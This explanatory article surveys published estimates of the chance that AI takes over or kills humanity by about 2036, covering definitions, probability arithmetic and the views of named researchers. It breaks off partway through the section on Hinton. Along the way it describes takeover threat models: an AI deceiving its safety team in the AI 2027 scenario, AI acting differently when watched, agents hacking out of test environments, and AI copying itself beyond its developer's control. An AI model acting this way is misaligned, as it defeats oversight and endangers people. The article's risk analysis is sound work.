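# Published estimates of the chance that AI takes control from humanity within ten years

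## What a ten-year takeover estimate claims

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, and people cannot regain it. It need not involve any deaths. Since 2022, researchers, company leaders, survey panels and forecasting platforms have estimated the probability of this or similar events. A ten-year estimate covers the period to about 2035 or 2036. Published figures range from far below 1% to above 50%.

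These estimates differ partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they are answering different questions. Anyone comparing two figures first needs to know which event each person had in mind, by what date, and on what assumptions.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most work people do, though sources define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

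### Four events that people run together

Takeover, in the narrow sense, requires that the AI systems themselves end up in charge. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines it as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. The definition excludes AIs that some human group controls, and also AIs that gain power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep to the deals. A coup in which a general used obedient AI to overthrow a government would therefore not count.

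Human disempowerment is a broader category than AI takeover. It means that humanity permanently loses the power to decide its own future, whether AI seizes that power or people hand it over gradually, for instance by letting AI run companies, armies and ministries until nobody could run them without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" in much the same sense, covering both AI systems that actively undermine human control and people who passively cede it, with no clear path back in either case. Every takeover is a disempowerment, so a consistent forecaster must give disempowerment a probability at least as high as takeover. The difference depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a gradual handover is.

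The other two events concern deaths. Extinction means that no humans are left. The other event is a catastrophe that kills a set share of humanity. The threshold might be a tenth of all people, or billions of people, which *Disambiguating Doom*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, calls "gigadeath". Either event could happen without a takeover if people built and used a weapon with AI's help.

How likely a takeover is to end in extinction depends on what the AIs would do once they had power. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation and have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction. The extinction cases contribute about 25 percentage points to the expected death rate. In the other cases, he expects around 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points.

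Greenblatt considers three ways in which people might die. The AIs might kill many people during the takeover to make it easier to win or hold on to power. They might actively want people dead, which he thinks is unlikely. Or they might expand industry until the Earth was no longer habitable, killing people as a by-product. This would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint concern for humans could be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a faint concern at perhaps 85 percent. A reader who replied to him accepted the structure of the argument but could not put that chance above 10 to 15 percent. Two people who agree on the chance of takeover can therefore give very different estimates of the chance of extinction.

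The table below gives the numbers of one invented person, who accepts Greenblatt's 25 percent and is thinking about events that begin by 2036.

| Event | Probability | How the person gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Human disempowerment | 35% | 20% from takeover, 15% from a gradual handover |
| AI takeover | 20% | Direct estimate |
| Catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity | 16% | 12% from takeovers that kill on that scale, 4% from humans using AI weapons |
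| Extinction following a takeover | 5% | A quarter of the takeovers |

If asked for "the chance that AI ends badly", this person could answer either 35 percent or 5 percent without changing their mind. The 5 percent includes extinction after 2036, because Redwood Research's definition counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years.

### The term p(doom)

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, and it reached a wider public in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Most published p(doom) figures are not ten-year estimates, because the people who give them usually don't specify an end date or an exact event.

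An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the second category is broad. *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same p(doom). One expects AI to take humans apart for their atoms. The other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may live quite well, but humanity loses nearly all of its future's potential value. Policies that would prevent the first outcome may do nothing to prevent the second.

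The confusion can also make people who agree look as if they disagree. A comment under Isaac King's 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes Alice and Bob, who both believe that disempowerment is very likely and that mass killing is not much of a concern. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and puts the chance of doom at 90 percent. Bob counts only killing, so he answers 5 percent and adds that AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is improbable. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is that Bob considers disempowerment acceptable for the sake of progress and Alice does not.

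King mostly complains that people use p(doom) with different dates and conditions in mind. He has seen it used to mean, among other things, the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after AGI, or after superintelligence, if anyone builds it. He adds that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future. News coverage tends to omit such details. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of 99.99 percent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with no end date for either.

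### Date, condition and care

The probability that AI has taken over by a given date can only rise as that date gets later. Someone who gives 12 percent for takeover by 2036 may well give 40 percent for takeover by 2100, and converting an estimate for 2100 into one for 2036 requires an assumption about how the risk is spread across the century. The end date of "within the next decade" also depends on when the phrase was used. In 2023 it meant by 2033, and now it means by 2036.

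Some forecasters instead count the ten years from the arrival of a technology. Suppose a person gives takeover a 20 percent chance within ten years of the arrival of AGI, and gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2036. If takeover needs AGI first, their probability of takeover by then is at most 10 percent. It should be lower, because an AGI that arrived in 2034 would have had only about two of the ten years.

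That example already contains a conditional estimate, a probability that holds only if something else is true. An unconditional estimate takes in everything the person expects to happen, including whatever governments and companies will do to reduce the danger. To get from one to the other, one weights each case by its own probability. Say that a person thinks takeover by 2036 is 30 percent likely if nobody slows AI development and 5 percent likely if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 40 percent chance:

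P(takeover) = 60% × 30% + 40% × 5% = 18% + 2% = 20%

Both "30 percent if there is no slowdown" and "20 percent" accurately report this person's view. A headline that gives the 30 percent without the "if" overstates the person's estimate by half. The estimate should also depend on what the condition excludes. "No slowdown" might rule out only a treaty between governments, or it might also rule out voluntary pauses by companies, and the probability should be higher the more protection the condition removes.

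Estimates also differ in how much thought went into them. King distinguishes a person's inside view, reached by their own reasoning, from their ultimate probability. A researcher whose own arguments point to 50 percent may notice that equally well-informed colleagues say 5, and settle on 20 as the figure to act on. In an interview, that researcher might give either 50 or 20. Other people offer their figure as no more than a feeling. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, gives an estimate of 10 to 20 percent, and that he told CNN anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

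A rough estimate can still be useful if its steps are written out. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", but he shows each step, so a reader who doubts the 85 percent can substitute another value and recalculate. A reader can't do this with an offhand reply on a podcast, which may also be less precise than it sounds. Suppose such a reply is accurate only to within a factor of ten, measured in odds. An answer of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, could then mean anything from about 1 percent (1 to 90) to about 53 percent (10 to 9).

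### Three factors and their product

For takeover in the narrow sense, a ten-year estimate breaks down into three parts:

P(takeover by 2036) = P(AI capable of it exists in time) × P(it seeks control, given that) × P(it succeeds, given both)

The first factor is whether anyone builds AI with the necessary abilities early enough for a takeover attempt to finish before the end date. The second is whether at least one such system tries. The third is whether the attempt succeeds despite the monitoring, security and other AI systems that people have on their side by then.

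Breaking the risk down like this is common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that over 100 experts helped produce, also lists three things that must all be present for a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the AI an opportunity. It attributes the disagreement among experts to these factors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step calculation divides the same chain into smaller steps.

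Some invented round numbers show what the multiplication does. A person who gives the three factors 60, 40 and 50 percent arrives at

60% × 40% × 50% = 12%

while a person who gives each of them 10 percent arrives at

10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

The second person's one in ten is what most people would call unlikely but worth bearing in mind, which is far from impossible. The two people differ sixfold, fourfold and fivefold on the three factors, and these gaps multiply to a 120-fold difference in their conclusions. If they agreed on the first person's values for the second and third factors, but the second person still gave capable AI only a 10 percent chance of arriving in time, the 0.1 percent would become 2 percent. So a hundredfold difference between two published estimates can come from several moderate differences of judgement, each of which would look ordinary by itself, without either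 side having made a gross error.

Some estimates are conditional on AI capable of takeover existing by 2036, which sets the first factor in the formula to 100 percent. The first person's estimate then rises from 12 percent to 20 percent, and the second person's from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 120-fold to 20-fold, although neither person has changed their mind.

The words "given that" and "given both" matter because the factors tend to rise and fall together. For example, developers who cannot tell whether their AI is misaligned will probably also be bad at stopping it. Multiplying separate estimates of each factor can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose capable AI exists and its developers are equally likely to be careless or careful. If they are careless, the AI has a 70 percent chance of seeking control and an attempt has an 80 percent chance of succeeding,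 so the chance of takeover is 56 percent. If they are careful, those chances are 10 and 20 percent, and the chance of takeover is 2 percent. The overall chance is the average of 56 and 2, or 29 percent. Averaging each factor first gives 40 and 50 percent, the same values as in the first example above, which multiply to 20 percent. That result is too low because most attempts come from the careless developers' AI, which makes the third factor, the chance of success given an attempt, about 73 percent rather than 50.

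Nobody can yet measure any of the three factors directly. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to say how capable a model must be before it is likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory safeguards, and they warn that capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand well. Forecasters therefore rely on judgement, and they assign the same concern to different factors. One may count strong security as a reason why AI capable of takeover will not exist in time, another as a reason why an attempt would fail. Readers can safely compare only the product of the factors between forecasters, and only when both mean takeover in the narrow sense. The formula excludes the gradual handover of power, because no AI needs to seek control in that case. Anyone who wants a probability for disempowerment has to estimate the gradual handover separately and add it.

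## Estimates of one in three and higher

Most of the people who publish estimates this high work on AI safety. Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, where Greenblatt also works. Until mid-2026, Alex Turner worked at Google DeepMind on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each of these estimates differs from every other in the event it covers, the date it runs to or the condition it assumes.

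| Person | When given | Event | End date | Condition | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years on, about 2036 | None | "like 35%" |
| Turner | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years on, 2036 | Unclear | 1 in 3 |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | End of 2030 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | About 50% |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | People cannot celebrate the holidays, because of a takeover or severe disruption | End of 2027 | None reported | 5–20% |
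| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Extinction, or something close to it | None | Unclear | 70% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Everyone on Earth dies | None | Someone builds superintelligence with present methods | Near certain |

Only Shlegeris and Turner gave ten-year estimates. Jurkovic's main figure is for a period that ends before 2036, so his estimate for 2036 on the same condition must be at least 50%.

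### Shlegeris: 35 percent for takeover

Shlegeris gave his estimate in a forum reply to a user who had asked for his probability that humans go extinct within ten years. He instead gave an unconditional probability of AI takeover, and added that takeover is the main reason he expects massive human fatalities in the next decade.

He gave no argument for the 35 percent, but he said in the same exchange that his views on the time between weak AGI and superintelligence are close to those in the AI Futures Model, a quantitative model that Kokotajlo's group publishes. If that interval is short, developers have little time to find and correct a misaligned system before it can outwit them. This is a reason to worry, but a person could accept it and still estimate the chance of takeover at 10 percent or 60 percent.

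The three factors from the previous section show how pessimistic someone has to be to reach 35 percent. Suppose a person gives a 70 percent chance that AI capable of takeover exists in time, a 70 percent chance that it then seeks control, and a 70 percent chance that it succeeds:

70% × 70% × 70% ≈ 34%

This person thinks each step is likely but not close to certain. Halving any one factor lowers the result to 17 percent. Other values would give the same product, and Shlegeris's reply contains no breakdown.

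Shlegeris mostly agrees with Greenblatt's estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of living people on average and carry a 25 percent chance of human extinction within 300 years. Greenblatt excludes cases in which well-informed people choose to die out or to turn themselves into something very different. When the forum user asked him when the deaths would happen, he replied that he imagined most of them within a few years of the takeover, and that full extinction might take considerably longer.

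Combining the two people's numbers gives

35% × 25% ≈ 9%

This is the chance of a takeover by 2036 that leads to extinction within the following three centuries. The chance that nobody is left alive in 2036 must be lower, because a takeover might not happen until 2035, and even after an early one some people might survive for decades. Assuming for illustration that a third of these extinctions were complete by 2036, the answer to the forum user's original question would be about 3 percent. Shlegeris's 35 percent is therefore compatible with an extinction estimate less than a tenth as large for the same ten years.

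If AI has a 35 percent chance of taking over in the next decade, and half of living people would be expected to die as a result, the average person has a 17.5 percent chance of dying because of such a takeover. Greenblatt expects most of the deaths to come quickly, so much of that risk falls before 2036.

All of this depends on Greenblatt's estimate of an 85 percent chance that the AI would care at least faintly about humans. The reader who put that chance at 10 to 15 percent would expect most takeovers to end in extinction. If 85 percent of takeovers did, the 35 percent chance of takeover would imply about a 30 percent chance of eventual extinction.

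### Turner: one in three that AI kills humanity

Turner gave almost the same number as Shlegeris, but for a much worse event. He told a conference in New Delhi that there is a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years without anyone instructing it to, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*.

Taken literally, Turner's claim is incompatible with Greenblatt's 25 percent, because if only a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, a one-in-three chance of extinction by takeover would require a 133 percent chance of takeover. Either Turner thinks takeover is far deadlier than Greenblatt does, or he was using "kill humanity" loosely. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), which covers the same talk, gives some support to the looser reading. It describes the event as human extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation, and mentions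 no end date. Billions of people could survive such a derailment, so a one-in-three chance of the broader event is a much less extreme claim and might be compatible with an extinction estimate well below 10 percent.

Turner also did not make clear what he assumed about future policy. He said that the outcome "depends on what we do next" and that he was describing what will happen if people keep creating AI as they do now. If his estimate of one in three is conditional on people continuing this way, his unconditional estimate should be lower, because he thinks changing how AI is created would reduce the risk. He told the audience that trustworthy AI is a solvable scientific problem, and he wants governments to license the largest training runs and slow them down.

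Turner's case for a high number starts with how companies make AI. Developers train a system on vast amounts of data, and it can acquire abilities and priorities that they do not understand, whereas engineers can assess a bridge against established principles because they understand the structure they designed. Turner says researchers do not know how to reliably give an AI a set of priorities and ensure that it follows them.

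Two safeguards might still catch a badly trained system, and Turner doubts both. Developers can test an AI before they rely on it, but it may behave differently when it detects that somebody is watching. People can also check its work, but a researcher at a leading AI company told Turner that people there had stopped doing so and were creating another AI to monitor the first. If developers cannot tell what the first system is trying to do, they have the same difficulty with the second. As evidence for these worries, Turner cites incidents from 2026 in which AI agents hacked real companies.

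He also expects AI to become dangerous soon. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, he says that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away. He considers persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity the abilities that matter most in an AI that might not follow human intentions, and he thinks strategic thinking will improve as companies give AI tasks such as running a business. He grants that progress is uneven, since AI already surpasses people in much of mathematics but still falls short in common sense. In an interview for NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he agreed with a forecast of AGI in two to three years. The two statements are consistent only if 12 to 18 months is an early possibility and later dates are more likely.

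The arguments in these reports make it plausible that a company could unknowingly build an AI that seeks control. They do not show how often that would happen, or explain why an AI that had won control would go on to kill everyone. According to NDTV Profit, Turner described his estimate of one in three as an intuitive assessment based on his experience in AI safety research.

### Jurkovic: a coin toss by 2030

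Jurkovic posted an open letter to his family on X on Thanksgiving, 26 November 2026. He wrote that the probability of humanity being destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 is "similar to that of a coin toss" unless the development of the most advanced AI is deliberately and substantially slowed (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*).

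Jurkovic's 50 percent covers more than takeover. He names three dangers: an AI that escapes control and breaks into critical infrastructure, people who use AI to build biological weapons, and leaders who hand too much decision-making power to machines. Only the first is the start of a takeover in the narrow sense. Someone could reach the same total with, for example, 35 percent for takeover, 10 percent for a voluntary handover and 5 percent for a man-made plague.

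Jurkovic's reasoning depends largely on how fast he expects AI to improve. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, he argues that AI will probably automate and accelerate much of AI research in 2027. Better AI would then produce better AI, and his median date for superintelligence, if nobody slows down, is perhaps early 2028. Companies would have to solve alignment during this acceleration. He thinks that in a substantial share of the cases where the leading company fails to do so, only aggressive slowing or a pause within the next 6 to 12 months could prevent a catastrophe. The last step of the argument is in the letter. Webdunia's *2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI* (2026) paraphrases it in Hindi as saying that superhuman AI could adopt goals that conflict with human survival, and that everyone on Earth could die as a result.

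The evidence that most influenced Jurkovic was a METR report from November 2026 on research inside Anthropic. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the report's main finding is that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration. In a note on his essay *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic then moved his median date for AGI from the end of 2029, his estimate in February 2026, to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

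This revision matters a great deal for a deadline as close as 2030. With the February date, there was an even chance that AGI would arrive only after 2029, leaving at most a year for disaster to follow. A 50 percent chance of disaster by the end of 2030 would then have required AGI to lead to disaster quickly and almost every time. With the November date, it requires much less. If superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown, a 50 percent chance of disaster implies that superintelligence leads to disaster about 60 percent of the time, leaving aside the dangers that do not need superintelligence.

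Jurkovic has defended his dates in writing but has not given a comparable argument for his estimate of roughly 60 percent. His letter and post explain why superintelligence could destroy or disempower humanity, but a reader who thinks it has a one in ten chance of doing so could accept almost everything else in them. Faisal notes that Jurkovic presents the numbers as personal assessments and has acknowledged that he sees higher risks than many of his peers.

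His unconditional estimate is probably well below 50 percent. On his forum page, Jurkovic puts the chance of a sane global agreement on AI development above 20 percent, and the chance that companies race ahead and start a loop of self-improvement within three years above 50 percent. Suppose that there is a 65 percent chance of no substantial slowdown, and that a slowdown would cut the risk to 10 percent. Then

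65% × 50% + 35% × 10% = 32.5% + 3.5% = 36%

The 65 and the 10 are invented, but they are consistent with what he has written. With numbers like these, a headline figure of one in two becomes roughly one in three.

Jurkovic's 5 to 20 percent for the end of 2027 covers severe disruption of everyday life as well as an out-of-control AI taking over, so some of this probability belongs to futures in which people remain fully in charge. He also made separate forecasts of more specific dangers for the period to July 2027. He gives a 25 percent chance of public reports that an advanced AI has copied itself out of its developer's control without instruction. If that happens, he thinks it is 50 percent likely that the developer will be unable to convince safety researchers that it has deleted every copy. Multiplying the two gives about a 12 percent chance of an AI at large that nobody can easily remove.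 He gives a 5 percent chance of a blackout lasting more than a day and affecting over 10 million people in a country at peace, and a 1 percent chance that an AI-assisted biological weapon spreads and eventually kills more people than COVID did.

Readers can check these shorter forecasts in July 2027. The results will be better evidence of Jurkovic's judgement about incidents than about takeover, because an AI that has escaped onto the internet is still far from controlling the world.

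In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi, who also expects rapid progress, considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will lose control over its future in 2027. He worries that some people have overreacted to the METR report. He also relays a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, but gives no probability for it.

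### Kokotajlo: 70 percent and the AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo gave an estimate of 70 percent in July 2026 on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. It is the highest figure here that is not conditional on someone first building superintelligence, and the hardest to interpret. *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction At Seventy*, a blog post by gcoleman86, describes it as the chance that AI's current path ends with everyone dead, or with an outcome so close to that that the difference doesn't matter. Sobat's blurb for the interview, in *No one is ready for what's coming*, describes it as the chance that AI leads to human extinction. Neither account gives an end date, so the figure is best read as a p(doom), not a ten-year estimate.

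Converting Kokotajlo's estimate to a ten-year figure requires a further assumption about timing. If four-fifths of the catastrophes he fears would happen by 2036, the figure would be 56 percent, and if half would, it would be 35 percent. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* (2026) reports that his group moved its dates later around January 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them earlier again in November.

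*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, is the fullest written case for an estimate like his. In the scenario, an American company uses AI agents to speed up its AI research. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and the human staff gradually lose the ability to check its work. In late 2027, the company's most advanced system is better at AI research than any person, and the safety team finds signs that it has been deceiving them. A small committee must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese competitor close behind.

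In one ending the committee carries on. The AI designs a successor that serves the AI's own goals, and officials give this successor more and more authority because it performs well and they fear China will do the same with its AI. Once it no longer needs people, it kills them. In the other ending the committee pulls back, and the company switches to systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, although hard political questions remain.

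The scenario is an argument for a high estimate because each decision in it makes sense to someone who believes a competitor will go ahead anyway. People hand the AI most of what it needs to take power, so it does not have to fight for it. According to gcoleman86, Kokotajlo treats the first ending as the default and the second as the exception. His team also ran war games in which participants played the White House, Beijing, the AI companies and the AI itself, to see how often the outcome was still a disaster. The results depend heavily on what the players believe about the AI's goals and abilities, so the games are more useful for studying how governments might blunder than for estimating how likely a hostile AI is.

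A detailed story cannot establish a probability of 70 percent by itself. If a scenario has five steps and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before, the whole sequence has a 59 percent chance. To go higher, Kokotajlo has to believe that many different paths lead to the same result, so blocking one would not help much. Whether that is true is probably the most important disagreement behind these numbers. Three things that each have a 70 percent chance have a 34 percent chance of all happening. That is the chance of disaster for someone who thinks disaster requires three such things, as in the example for Shlegeris, but someone who thinks survival requires three, such as a slowdown, a solution to alignment and compliance by every company, arrives at a 66 percent chance of disaster.

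Several critics quoted by eWeek think that the scenario assumes too readily that intelligence leads to power. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, says that AI would need far more practical skill than it has, and that institutions, infrastructure and politics slow everything down. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, says that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that took decades to develop. *AI 2027* answers that competition makes officials cut through the usual delays, because they are afraid of losing. The objections are also weaker against a ten-year estimate than against the scenario's own dates, since a delay of three or four years would still leave time for a takeover by 2036.

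A longer delay would matter more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much weaker performance than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is growing. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, so his evidence does not directly contradict METR's findings about that company.

Kokotajlo has a better forecasting record than most people in this debate. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI development to 2026, and eWeek credits him with anticipating the rise of chatbots and the technique of giving an AI more computing time to answer. That record is evidence about the first of the three factors, how soon capable AI will exist, but it is almost no evidence about whether such an AI would seek control or succeed, because no forecasts about that have been tested yet.

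Kokotajlo's group followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. *Plan A* proposes that the United States and China agree by 2029 to make frontier AI development fully transparent to each other, and so delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Richard Ngo, who advised on the plan, has criticised the group for underestimating domestic politics and relying too much on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The second criticism also applies to *AI 2027*. If capabilities rose more gradually, people would have more chances to see a system misbehave while they could still switch it off, and the 70 percent estimate would be harder to defend.

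### Yudkowsky and Soares: near certainty, on a condition

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their book-length argument for this is the fullest given for any claim in the table. The claim has no date, and they do not say that anyone will build superintelligence by 2036.

Their argument, like Turner's, begins with the fact that developers train AI without designing its inner workings. Training rewards a system for behaving well on the tasks developers set, but many different goals could produce that behaviour, so the AI's actual goals are unlikely to be the ones its developers wanted. A superintelligence would pursue its goals with great skill, and very few possible goals are best served by leaving the Earth's land, energy and raw materials to humans. People could not stop it,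 because it would be better than they are at planning, persuasion and inventing technology.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect developers to learn this skill by trial and error, because tests on weaker systems only show how an AI behaves when it could not win a conflict with humanity. People must not fail the first test of how it behaves when it could win. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain, while Turner, who starts from a similar view of training, puts the chance at one in three.

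Greenblatt makes the clearest challenge to the last part of the argument, saying that even a faint concern for humans could be enough for AI to keep some alive. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect AI to have even that much concern. Other critics reject an earlier step because they think developers can learn enough from weaker systems to train stronger ones safely. Turner's view that trustworthy AI is a solvable scientific problem is consistent with this, given enough time.

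To get a ten-year estimate from the book's claim, a person also needs a probability that superintelligence will be built with present methods in that time. Someone who fully accepts the claim but puts that probability at 10 percent by 2036, perhaps because they expect governments to ban it, will have an estimate slightly under 10 percent. If they put it at 80 percent, their estimate could be nearly 80. News reports that list Yudkowsky or Soares at 95 percent or more beside other people's ten-year estimates leave out this probability.

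Yudkowsky's one commitment with a date is a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether the world will end before 1 January 2030. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he, as the optimist, pays first, so Yudkowsky can spend the money while the world lasts. Yudkowsky pays back a larger sum if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030.

The bet also works as a loan, so it does not reveal a probability. Suppose the pessimist receives $100 and must repay $200 twelve years later. He is borrowing at about 6 percent a year, and anyone who would otherwise pay 10 percent should accept even if he thinks AI is harmless.

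## Estimates of ten to twenty-five percent from AI companies and Geoffrey Hinton

Three of the four people in the table below work for companies that build advanced AI. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk founded its competitor xAI. The fourth, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google in 2023 and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. Their estimates are similar but refer to different outcomes, ranging from the death of every human to things going "really, really badly".

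| Person | When given | Event | End date | Condition | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years on, 2036 | None stated | Over 10% |
| Hinton | Before August 2026 | AI contributes to human extinction | Thirty years on | None stated | About 10% |
| Hinton | Before his September 2026 remark | AI causes human extinction | None | None stated | 10–20% |
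| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years on, 2036 | None stated | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Musk | July 2026 | Humans no longer in charge of the world | Ten years on, 2036 | None stated | Expects it, gives no number |
| Musk | March 2025, again in July 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe | None | None stated | 10–20% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated | 25% |
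| Amodei | September 2026 | Something goes wrong | None | The industry takes the right path | "Very low" |
| Amodei | September 2026 | Something goes wrong | None | The industry takes the wrong path | Possibly above 10% |

Only Hubinger's figure and Hinton's latest remark put a number on a disaster within ten years.

### Hubinger: over 10 percent for extinction

Hubinger gave his figure in reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Coxon had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and on 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability.

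Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. Researchers see the danger and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon does not think private companies should make that decision alone.

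Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is a lower limit, so his actual estimate could be 11 percent or 40 percent. He stated no condition, so the figure is presumably unconditional.

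In a follow-up post quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger said he considers the risk from present models low. He is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves AI, which he says is happening faster than Anthropic expected. Anthropic had also rated the danger from its models low in its August 2026 risk assessment, but with less confidence than before, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

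The risk can be low today and high by 2036. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, someone who gives it an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2036 reaches a total risk of 10 percent if they think it would then have a 12.5 percent chance of killing everyone by that year. Someone who gives it a 40 percent chance of arriving reaches the same total if they put the second probability at 25 percent. Hubinger did not publish his estimate of either the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 or the chance that it would then kill everyone by that year.

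If a takeover has a 25 percent chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, Hubinger's estimate implies at least a 40 percent chance of takeover, which is more than Shlegeris's 35 percent. So Hubinger either considers takeover more likely than Shlegeris does, or thinks it would be much more likely to cause extinction than Greenblatt does, or was using "kill all humans" loosely. The last is possible. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who also replied to Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

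Marks gave more of the reasoning than Hubinger did. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, although nobody had asked them to. These incidents show that AI systems will sometimes break through limits in pursuit of a task. Seeking control of the world would go much further, and Marks did not say how likely he thinks that is.

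The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the incidents are weak evidence about superintelligence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he attributes them to one narrow kind of system, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and then carries it out. The dangerous versions have hacking tools and a model with its guardrails removed, and they run for days with few checks on their actions and no human supervision. Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building them while losing almost none of their projected revenue. He also doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven.

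If Newport is right about that, superintelligence is unlikely to arrive within ten years, and Hubinger's estimate should be much lower. Newport's proposed remedy is a weaker reply to Hubinger, because a forecast has to be about what the companies will do, and Newport himself says they are rushing to give these agents more power and autonomy.

Hubinger's number may also be less precise than a reader expects. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone using it that way means that extinction is a serious possibility, and might also accept 5 or 20 percent.

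### Hinton: the same 10 percent in a third of the time

Sources give different versions of Hinton's earlier estimates. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*, about a July 2026 interview with Musk, reports that Hinton had estimated about a 10 percent chance of AI contributing to human extinction over the next three decades. Axios lists 10 to 20 percent with no end date, and Hinton calls such numbers gut feeling.

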